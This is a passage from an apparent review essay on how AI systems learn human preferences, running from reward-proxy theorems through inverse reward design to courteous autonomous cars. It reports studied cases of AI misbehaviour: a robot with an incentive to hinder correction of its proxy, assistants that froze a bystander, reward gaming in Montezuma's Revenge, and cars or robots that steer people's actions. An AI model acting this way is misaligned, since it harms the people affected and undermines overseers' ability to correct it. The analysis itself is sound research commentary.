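| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Raising speed from 2 to 5 makes the person better off, so a developer who stopped testing there would think the proxy was good. At 8, the person is no better off than at 2, and their utility falls without limit as speed approaches 10. The robot restricts the person's freedom only as a side effect of raising speed.

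The outcome depends heavily on how low freedom can fall, though. If a law, or a door the robot cannot lock, kept freedom at 3 or above, the robot would stop at a speed of 7. Utility would then be 3.04, which still leaves the person better off than at the start. The theorem applies to losses that can become arbitrarily bad and to a robot that never stops optimising. It doesn't prove that a weak system with an incomplete reward does more harm than good.

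### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example this would achieve nothing, because a speed of 2 and a freedom of 8 already use the full budget of 10. They also admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

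The second remedy is to let the person intervene. At regular intervals they look at the state of the world and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of freedom for a small gain in speed before the first check. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which doesn't waste resources and reduces an attribute omitted from its proxy only to benefit those included.

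With an efficient robot, the person should put into the proxy whatever they care about most at the moment. The paper measures this by an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the gain in utility from a small increase divided by the increase in C. In the example it is 1/2 for speed and 1/8 for freedom at the start, so speed is the right proxy. The two are equal at 5, where the person should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a proxy guarantees improvement near the current state, so a person who keeps updating it can string together safe steps, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. With more attributes this process can stall before reaching the best state. Combining the two remedies does reach it: the proxy always includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the rest alone. (These proofs assume smooth functions,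 diminishing returns in U and a convex C.)

All this is encouraging for learning what people want as they go along, but it assumes that the person knows what they currently value most and remains able to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention in passing that the robot must not hinder such changes. A robot that planned ahead would have a reason to hinder them, because its speed stops rising at 5 if the person can switch the proxy there, but can reach 9.9 if they can't. The freedom to correct the robot is one of the freedoms that the speed proxy leaves out.

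### Options that fade without anyone removing them

People can also effectively lose options that are still available to them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among four equally good options while an AI system learns what the person values and makes suggestions.

The first simulation examines how the system comes to rank some options above others. One option always pays 1, another pays 4 a quarter of the time, another pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the last pays 100 one time in a hundred. Each is worth 1 on average, so the system should not rank any option above the rest. The person picks at random, while the system only observes and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the option that pays 10 ranked highest 31 percent of the time, and the option that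 pays 100 ranked highest only 18 percent of the time. Estimates of riskier options vary more, which affects how often each option ranks highest.

In the next simulation, a person chose among four options with equal average rewards, whose values drifted at random to represent everything in life that changes a person's tastes. Without a system making suggestions, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added a system that suggested the option it estimated the person valued most, and assumed that its influence also raised that option's value by 1/200 of the random drift. By the end of 10,000 steps, the person was choosing just one option.

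Even such a small nudge can matter, because nudges in the same direction add up while random steps mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, the typical distance from the start is about 100, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 shift the position by 50. A suggestion also raises an option's value, which makes the system more likely to suggest it again.

The result depends heavily on that nudge, which the researchers wrote into the simulation instead of having the system learn it. Mitelut and colleagues argue that a system seeking approval will tend to simplify people's goals, because predictable people are easier to satisfy, but the simulation doesn't test this. Whether the result counts as constraint is also debatable, because the other three options were still available and the person had stopped wanting them, which is closer to manipulation.

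The person even collected more reward with the system than without it, judged by the values they had by then. This is a loss only if options are worth something apart from the satisfaction they bring. Mitelut and colleagues think they are, and want systems to score the loss of options separately, with a penalty that could outweigh any gain elsewhere. In the simulation, restricting the system to the person's initial values helped somewhat, but the options still narrowed. A hard limit on how far the system could shift an option's value preserved the choices. The researchers fairly call that result trivial, but the limit serves the same purpose as making the robot unable to lock the door.

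### What trained systems have done

The wall, Overcooked kitchen and speed proxy examples are derivations, so they show only which behaviour would score best. The fading-options example is a toy simulation with the crucial step put in by hand. There is less evidence from systems that *learned* to obstruct people.

The clearest case comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), in which Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants in small grids containing boxes, walls and two simulated people. One was the user, whom the assistant was meant to help reach a series of goals. The other was a bystander whose own goals did not count towards the assistant's reward. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later, and compared this with their effect in the same grid when the assistant acted at random.

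Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it reduced the bystander's influence in 49 percent of layouts when it could only push nearby boxes, in 61 percent when it could also pull them, and in 58 percent when it could move any box from anywhere. It reduced the bystander's influence in 96 percent when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In the layout that the researchers examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

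The lower figures are harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, any drop in influence counts, however small, and the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but few people would call leaving it there obstruction. It is harder to dismiss the jump from 58 to 96 percent once the assistant could freeze the bystander.

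Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the user's control over the grid without inferring a goal. It had the same power to freeze people but reduced the bystander's influence in only 27 percent of layouts. Its reward calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had less reason to stop them.

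This looks like a result of the incomplete proxy. The reward leaves out the bystander's freedom, so the assistant restricts the bystander to benefit the user. This is also a warning about learning human utilities in general, because the assistant that froze people was the one trying to serve a particular person's goal. But the person it obstructed was neither the one it was helping nor the source of its reward, and both people were computer programs that followed fixed rules.

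In the human study for *CooT* (2025), which trains agents to adapt to unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, several participants also complained that their AI partners blocked their way. One described a partner that stood still while both ovens were full of soup, leaving the participant unable to do anything. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures failed coordination by counting collisions between human and AI players per dish delivered, and reports that its training method reduces them.

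These partners were probably just clumsy. In Overcooked both players normally share the score, so a partner who blocks a full oven loses points too. Better training should make that kind of obstruction rarer, as the collision counts suggest, but it should make obstruction that raises the reward more common, at least until the system reaches the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues could almost have compared the two, because they used a shared reward and a reward for the assistant's own blocks in the same game, but those assistants built so little of the house that they had hardly anything to gain from keeping the player out.

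## How can a system learn what a person wants?

Nobody can observe Ruth's utility function, but her choices depend on it, so each choice is evidence about it. Most methods that use this evidence share three steps. The designers assume a human model, which gives the probability of each choice Ruth might make under each utility function she might have. The system observes what she chooses. It then shifts its belief towards the utility functions under which that choice was likely.

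*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this scheme covers many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and pressing an off switch. In the simplest version, the system finishes learning before it starts to act. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) points out that a system learning while it acts alongside the person still needs a human model to interpret what the person does.

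### One cup of tea

The usual human model treats the person as *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. If u is a candidate utility function and c is one of the options, then

P(c | u) = exp(β · u(c)) / Σ exp(β · u(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the available options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never misses the best option. Psychologists and economists use the same formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that the person gets, on average, within a fixed distance of the best outcome, and nothing further about how she chooses.

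The system starts with a *prior* P(u), its belief in each utility function before the choice. Bayes' rule gives its belief afterwards:

P(u | c) = P(c | u) · P(u) / Σ P(c | u′) · P(u′),

where this sum runs over all the candidate utility functions u′.

Suppose Ruth's robot is considering two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, she values tea at 2 and coffee at 0. Under hypothesis B, she values tea at 0 and coffee at 1. The robot starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and Ruth picks tea.

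- Under A, the probability of tea is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.
- Under B, it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.72, or about 0.27.
- The new belief in A is 0.5 · 0.88 / (0.5 · 0.88 + 0.5 · 0.27), or about 0.77.

A second cup of tea would raise the belief in A to 0.91, whereas a coffee instead would lower it to 0.35.

How far the belief moves depends on β. The first cup would have moved it only to 0.54 with β at 0.1, but to 0.99 with β at 5. If Ruth prefers coffee and opened the wrong tin, a robot with β at 5 would be almost certain of the wrong preference.

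### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and answers

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a utility function from behaviour, usually from demonstrations of a task. In the formula, the options are all the courses of action the person could have taken, and the demonstration is the one she chose. If Ruth washes her grandmother's bowl by hand and leaves everything else to soak, the robot's belief shifts towards utility functions that give the bowl special weight. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* keeps a probability for every candidate utility function and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with each demonstration. In a kitchen, there are far too many possible courses of action to sum over in the denominator, so researchers approximate the sum or find only the single utility function that makes the demonstrations most likely.

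In a comparison, the person sees two courses of action, A and B, and picks one. The Boltzmann formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which she picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β · (u(B) − u(A)))). At β = 1, this is the formula already given for fitting a learned reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. That pipeline normally produces one best-fitting function with no measure of uncertainty. A system that optimises that function hard enough can exploit its errors.

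Comparisons take less effort than demonstrations but often reveal less. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to get past a rug. If a person compares a path across the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal, her answer gives evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not about the goal. If she demonstrates the path around the rug, she also gives evidence about the goal, because she could have ended the path somewhere else.

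A person can correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. Utility functions score whole movements, so the system must work out which whole movement the person wanted from that push. One method smoothly bends the planned path so that it passes through the point the person pushed the arm to. The system then treats that path as the person's choice over the paths that other pushes would have produced.

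When a person pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the reason is often ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the push. They propose letting the person rearrange the scene while the robot repeats the same motion. If she moves only the laptop, only the laptop can explain the correction. They tested this with a cup next to the laptop. Their best model learned from the scene edits that the laptop was what mattered, but none of their models learned this from pushes. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so they don't yet know whether other people would choose to give feedback this way.

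A robot must also translate answers to direct questions into behaviour. Suppose it asks about the washing-up and Ruth replies, "Don't touch the bowl." The robot could obey her literally by standing still. Jeon and colleagues avoid this reading by treating a sentence as a choice among the things the person could have said. Ruth would probably have said "Stop" if she had wanted the robot to do nothing.

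As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot considers only two behaviours, standing still and washing everything except the bowl. Ruth values the one she wants at 2 and the other at 0. "Don't touch the bowl" fits both behaviours, so it is worth 1 to her on average, whichever she wants. "Stop" fits only standing still, so it is worth 2 if she wants that and 0 if she doesn't. With β at 1, she would say "Don't touch the bowl" with probability 0.27 if she wanted the robot to stand still, and 0.73 if she wanted it to wash the rest. If the robot initially considers both equally likely, hearing "Don't touch the bowl" makes it 73 percent confident that it should wash the rest. In practice, the hard part is working out which behaviours fit a sentence.

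The robot can treat even Ruth's evening thumbs-up as evidence of what she wants instead of as the reward itself. People praise and scold relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a thumbs-up as a choice of what the robot did over what the person had expected it to do. This interpretation does not prevent the Cover-up policy on its own. If the designers assume that Ruth saw everything, the robot will treat her seven thumbs-up as evidence that she likes dirty pans in her cupboards. If their model of Ruth accounts for what she cannot see, it predicts a thumbs-up whether the pans are clean or hidden, so the robot learns little from it.

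A system can also choose which kind of feedback to request by estimating which would change its beliefs most on average. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations worked best early, when the system had little information, and comparisons worked best later, for refining its estimate of what the person wanted.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function by hand is also making a choice. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a system should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and the written version may be silent or wrong about everything else. So the researchers assumed that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environment where she tried it out:

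P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here M̃ is the training environment, w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, and w\* is the list of weights that would capture what she wants. The average E is over the paths ξ that she expects the robot to take in M̃ when it follows w̃. The features φ(ξ) describe a path, for example by counting its steps on grass, so w\* · φ(ξ) is the path's true value to her. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a belief about w\*. This takes a lot of computation, because the normalising constant depends on how the robot would behave under every other reward she might have written.

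The researchers tested the idea in a grid world with a designer called Alice. She wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she writes a reward that works on a training map of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps also contain 5 percent lava, which she never thought about. On a map without lava, her reward leads to the same behaviour whether her true weight on lava is −100 or +100. The likelihood is therefore equal for both, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before seeing her reward. A robot that took the reward literally might drive through the lava. The researchers' robot avoided routes that would be terrible under some plausible w\*, and it entered lava substantially less often.

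*Inverse Reward Design* also modelled a form of reward gaming. The robot had two sensors that agreed about the terrain during training. At test time, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava if it was closer than the target, while the cautious robot tended to go where both sensors reported a target. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell instead of terrain labels. The method still helped, but both robots did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that forced every cell into one of the three familiar terrains and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

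Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Alice was also imaginary, and the researchers chose her rewards or generated them at random, so the experiment does not test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the method so that designers can write a separate reward for each environment instead of finding one that works everywhere. The system combines these rewards by multiplying their likelihoods.

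### What watching cannot settle

Every calculation so far has assumed that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they prefer. Suppose instead that Ruth values tea at −2 and coffee at 0, but tends to pick what she likes least, with β at −1. The two minus signs cancel in the Boltzmann formula, so she picks tea with probability 0.88, just as she would if she valued tea at 2 and β were 1. Both explanations predict the same probabilities for every choice she could make, so watching her for longer won't show which is true. Asking her won't either, because her answer is also a choice, and if she tends to pick the worst option, she will tend to give the wrong answer.

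*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The paper calls the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The consequences could be severe, because whatever policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

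Armstrong and Mindermann show that this kind of ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program. Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, such as that Ruth wants nothing and just acts as she does, or that she wants exactly what she does. The researchers argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than these because it has to describe her particular biases. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number first can shift how much people offer for goods, and a full description would have to include how much more this happens with chocolate than with wine.

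People work out each other's wants all the time and often agree about them, so the problem is less hopeless than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that designers can build such assumptions into a system. For example, few people would object to requiring β to be positive, which rules out the tea-hating Ruth. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary and that behavioural data cannot confirm it.

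Subtler errors are harder to rule out. Suppose Ruth eats biscuits whenever they are in the cupboard but, on reflection, wishes she didn't. Milli proves that a system that ignores temptation cannot learn these preferences from what a person consumes. It can learn them by asking which of two sets of options she would rather face later. Ruth, for example, might prefer a cupboard without biscuits. If the person foresees her own weakness, the system can learn her preferences over sets drawn from n items with a number of questions proportional to n² log n, or approximate them with a number proportional to n log n. The method depends on that foresight, which some people lack.

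### How reliable is this person?

Designers who assume a positive β still have to choose its size. Many researchers set it to 1 or use the same value for every kind of feedback, although picking the better of two videos is much easier than steering a robot arm. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), estimated β separately for each kind. They gave the person a known goal and chose the β that best explained how well the person pursued it.

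In simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under their true utility function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the system all but rules out that function, as the robot did when it saw Ruth open the wrong tin.

A fitted β also helped when the simulated people were not Boltzmann-rational. It improved learning from short-sighted people and those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because in some cases no value of β came close to describing their behaviour. The simulations also showed that starting with demonstrations and moving on to comparisons is not always best, because comparisons were more informative from the start when people chose unreliably.

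Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from these demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system used its estimates to choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is tiny, and the method requires the person to adopt someone else's goal temporarily, which the researchers admit will be difficult in some settings.

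A single β for each kind of feedback still assumes that people pay equal attention to everything they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been unable to attend to everything at once. The model gives each feature i a weight θᵢ for how much she cares about it and a value βᵢ for how consistently she attends to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so the robot can't tell from them whether she doesn't care about a feature or isn't attending to it. This resembles the tea problem but is milder, and here asking the person can help.

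Their system looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the researchers compared this method with making a plain request and with letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first. They scored the learned reward by the true value of the movements it ranked highest, on a scale where 1 spans the full range of values among the test movements. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the uncertain feature, but lowered it by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

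The differences are statistically clear but small. In the study, the explanation always named the right feature, but a deployed robot would sometimes ask about the wrong one. The researchers had also told participants in advance to care about all four features, so the study tested whether explanations direct attention, not whether they reveal what someone privately wants.

### Means mistaken for ends

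A system can have the right β and still misread a choice, because people often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

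An assistant that makes this error, valuing the steps towards a goal, can get stuck at one of them and not reach the goal. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. It leads to the *instrumental goal*, which gives a reward of −1 per time step and where the system can stay indefinitely. From there the system can move to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and then returns the system to the common state.

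Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two states. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the instrumental goal 5 points instead of −1.

| Policy | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the terminal goal | 105 / 102 ≈ 1.03 | 99 / 102 ≈ 0.97 |
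| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

The system stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst possible result for the person. In this example, a learned reward above about 1 at the instrumental goal is enough to cause this, even though the terminal goal is worth 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a learned reward counts even a small part of the value of what a state leads to as value of the state itself, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

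The usual way of learning from comparisons can produce this mixture. Most developers assume that people compare two clips by adding up the reward within each one. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count how promising each clip's last state is. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward then equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant, so the system treats means entirely as ends. If ε is 1/100, it gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a blend of the true reward and the long-run value, which still gives the instrumental goal too much reward.

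The proofs cover only this three-state world, but a system trained on human feedback behaved similarly in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. It was learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where completing the level required climbing a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, where success was near, and the system stayed there instead of finishing the level. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem wherever a valuable goal is hard to revisit and a promising step towards it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value short spells without handwashing. A cured patient would leave, so the system might keep prompting one-minute spells and never build up to longer ones.

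### Changing the question

If people's answers don't match the developers' assumptions, the developers can change either the answers or the assumptions. One alternative assumption is that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available decisions, rather than by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in the clip. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than buying a losing one, but both purchases are poor decisions when judged by regret. Earlier experiments found that regret fits people's comparisons better than partial return does.

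*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tried to change people's answers to fit a preference model. Participants learned a delivery game in which each move took away 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. Some were shown the partial return or regret of each route. Others were taught beforehand to calculate one of these quantities. For a third group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage answers based on partial return, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage answers based on regret.

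In the table's third column, "yes" means a statistically significant shift towards the target. The last column shows whether reward functions learned from the answers led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from a control group's answers. The researchers judged this from graphs.

| Intervention | Target | Did answers shift towards it? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
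| Show the quantity on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

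Showing people the numbers worked well in groups of about 40, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what the system is trying to learn. Training and rewording are practical, but the researchers tested them on only nine or ten people per group. Training people in regret had no measurable effect on their answers in a new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the untrained group's answers already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for a shift.

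Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so even a small gain would be worthwhile, but the effects were hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, to get them to consider both the points earned and the prospects afterwards. The answers instead shifted significantly towards regret, with no significant shift towards the intended standard.

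Interventions like these influence people's feedback for the benefit of an algorithm, which is uncomfortably close to the behaviour that learning utilities is supposed to prevent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express what they want. They could compare the learned rewards with a known goal because they had first taught everyone the point values. Nobody has a known goal to compare against in Ruth's kitchen. If a new question changed her answers, it would be hard to tell whether it had helped her express what she wants or had only made her answers easier for the algorithm to fit.

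## Is it enough to know a person's utility, or must the system also pursue it?

Learning a person's utility function can improve a robot's predictions without changing its goal. Suppose Ruth's robot learns through inverse reinforcement learning that she values her grandmother's bowl above everything else in the kitchen. It can then take care with the bowl. But if it still earns a point for each pan it washes itself, it could also balance the bowl on top of the dirty pans, because Ruth won't risk moving it and will leave the pans to the robot.

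A system can use a learned utility function in three ways. It can pursue its own reward and use the function only to predict what the person will do. It can give the person's utility some weight alongside its own reward. Or it can take the person's utility as its whole goal, as in the assistance games that Laidlaw and colleagues favour.

### Predicting drivers in order to move them

Autonomous cars traditionally predict where other cars will go and plan to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, noted that drivers also react to the autonomous car, and built a planner that makes use of their reactions. They fitted a reward function to human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. Let x be the state of the road, u_R a manoeuvre the car might make, and u_H\*(x, u_R) the driver's best response under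 the fitted reward function. In the notation of Sadigh and colleagues, the car chooses the u_R that maximises

R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R)),

where R_R is the car's own reward. The driver's reward function enters this calculation only through the predicted response. If a manoeuvre leaves the driver worse off, the car loses nothing unless R_R happens to count the same thing.

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while the new planner merges in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. The car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first. Nobody programmed these tactics, and a user study suggests they work on real people.

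But the researchers chose some of the aims. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the lane switch and the junction as effects that the car can target. So the experiments show that a learned reward function helps a car influence people's movements, but they don't show that every car would have that aim. The paper also reports that a car like this drives more efficiently than one that treats people as obstacles. Such a car can also test how attentive or aggressive a driver is, for example by inching forward at a junction.

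These maneuvers aren't sinister in themselves, since human drivers edge forward and cut in every day, and reversing to let someone through is polite. The car uses the same calculation to produce both polite and pushy moves, and only its own reward determines which one it makes.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses one method both to help people and to beat them. The robot looks for *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would do different things next. It plans several moves ahead, weighing progress on the task against how much the person's next action would reveal. In a cooking task with 30 possible recipes, the robot might fetch a spoon, which suits both oatmeal and a parfait. By using up the steps that the recipes share, it pushes the person towards a step that reveals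 the recipe, such as fetching sugar instead of salt. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot steers the hider to such points to work out their strategy and catch them.

The method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives in both settings. The cook gives up a little choice in exchange for a better-informed helper, but the hider gets no benefit and is caught sooner. The method assumes that the robot has a list of the possible goals and that the person never switches between them, so it could infer the wrong goal if the cook changed her mind halfway through.

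### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

Selfish cost functions did little harm while cars kept out of everyone's way. According to Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, cars became more aggressive once they could plan around people's reactions, cutting drivers off and inching into junctions to go first. The better a car gets at optimising, the more depends on what it optimises. They therefore proposed adding a charge for inconvenience to the car's costs:

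C_car = C_self + λ · max(0, C_driver − C_alt).

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_driver is the driver's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is the driver's lowest possible cost in some comparison case, and λ sets the weight given to courtesy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting in lowers the car's own cost by 4 and raises the human driver's cost from 2 to 5. The penalty is λ times that increase. With λ at 1, the penalty is 3, so the car still cuts in. With λ at 2, the penalty is 6, so the car merges behind. Sun and colleagues penalize the increase instead of the driver's whole cost because the car would otherwise be penalized for delays it didn't cause, and might become too timid. The car gets no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the comparison case. They justify this with evidence that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

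The choice of comparison case can determine whether the car or the human driver goes first. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as before. They simulated a driver turning right into the path of an autonomous car. The car slowed down and let the driver turn under the first two comparisons, but went first under the third because the driver would have had to wait for it anyway. The third comparison uses the car's existing behaviour as the baseline, so a car already heading for the junction incurs no penalty for continuing.

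In the simulated merges, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap, and the driver braked less. When both cars were going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. It also waited for oncoming traffic before turning left, while the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake. The car planned only one second ahead and was given the driver's true cost function, so these simulations show the effect of the courtesy term when the car has nothing to learn about the driver.

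Courtesy to one driver can inconvenience others. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, and the car had to wait for an oncoming driver before pulling out. With a high enough λ, it backed up to stop a third vehicle, which was following it, from getting in the oncoming driver's way. Its objective included inconvenience to the driver but not to the third vehicle. Similarly, the assistant that Yang and colleagues trained froze a bystander to benefit its user. No person was driving the third vehicle, and Sun and colleagues count the manoeuvre as collaboration, though they doubt that it would be practical on a real road.

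People seem to drive as if their own cost function included a courtesy term. Sun and colleagues took 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and used 100 of them to learn two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. When they tested both on the other 53, the version with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to the drivers' actual paths. This offers a way to set λ, but Sun and colleagues caution that people may not want a car to optimise a model of how humans drive.

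### An agent that helps because helping pays

Many commercial systems have goals that differ from their users' goals. Azaria, in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, gives the examples of a website chatbot meant to sell a product and a navigation app that may send drivers past particular places to collect data. He objects to the usual practice of fitting a fixed model to people's behaviour and planning against it. He argues that agents built this way are bound to be selfish, need more data because they must learn what people do without knowing why, and fail when people adapt. For example, if a car stopped whenever someone seemed about to cross a motorway, more people might try to cross.

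One of his proposed remedies is for the agent to maximise

β · u(agent) + (1 − β) · u(human).

Here β is the weight on the agent's own utility, not the β that measured how reliably people choose. Shapira and Azaria (2022) derived a value for β and tested it on people in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*. They call the agent SARL, for "socially aware reinforcement learning", but say it is still selfish. It takes the person's outcome into account only because this raises its own score.

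They give two reasons why the system should also pursue the person's utility. First, a model of a person trained on limited data will be wrong in places, and people will mostly depart from it in directions that suit themselves. These departures are less likely to disrupt a plan that already suits the person. Second, people may return favours, or take revenge on a selfish partner even when this harms them too.

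To find the best β, let H be the agent's expected return under the best policy and L some low return. Let μ be the accuracy with which the human model predicts a single step, and ρ the correlation between the agent's total reward and the person's in games already played. Shapira and Azaria assume that effort spent on the person's utility earns the agent L + ρ(H − L). Effort spent on its own utility earns it L + μ(H − L) if the model stays accurate. With only these assumptions, the agent should always be entirely selfish or entirely altruistic, depending on whether μ or ρ is larger. But they expect the model to become less accurate as the agent moves away from what the person wants, so they replace μ with (1 − β/2)μ, which falls to half of μ when the agent is fully selfish. The agent's expected return is then

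v = β[L + (1 − β/2)μ(H − L)] + (1 − β)[L + ρ(H − L)]

= L + (H − L)[μβ − μβ²/2 + ρ(1 − β)].

The slope of v with respect to β is (H − L)(μ − μβ − ρ). Setting this to zero gives

β = 1 − ρ/μ.

If ρ is 0.4, a model with an accuracy of 0.5 gives a β of 0.2, and a perfect model gives a β of 0.6. So the better the agent can predict someone, the less weight it puts on what they want.

### What happened with real players

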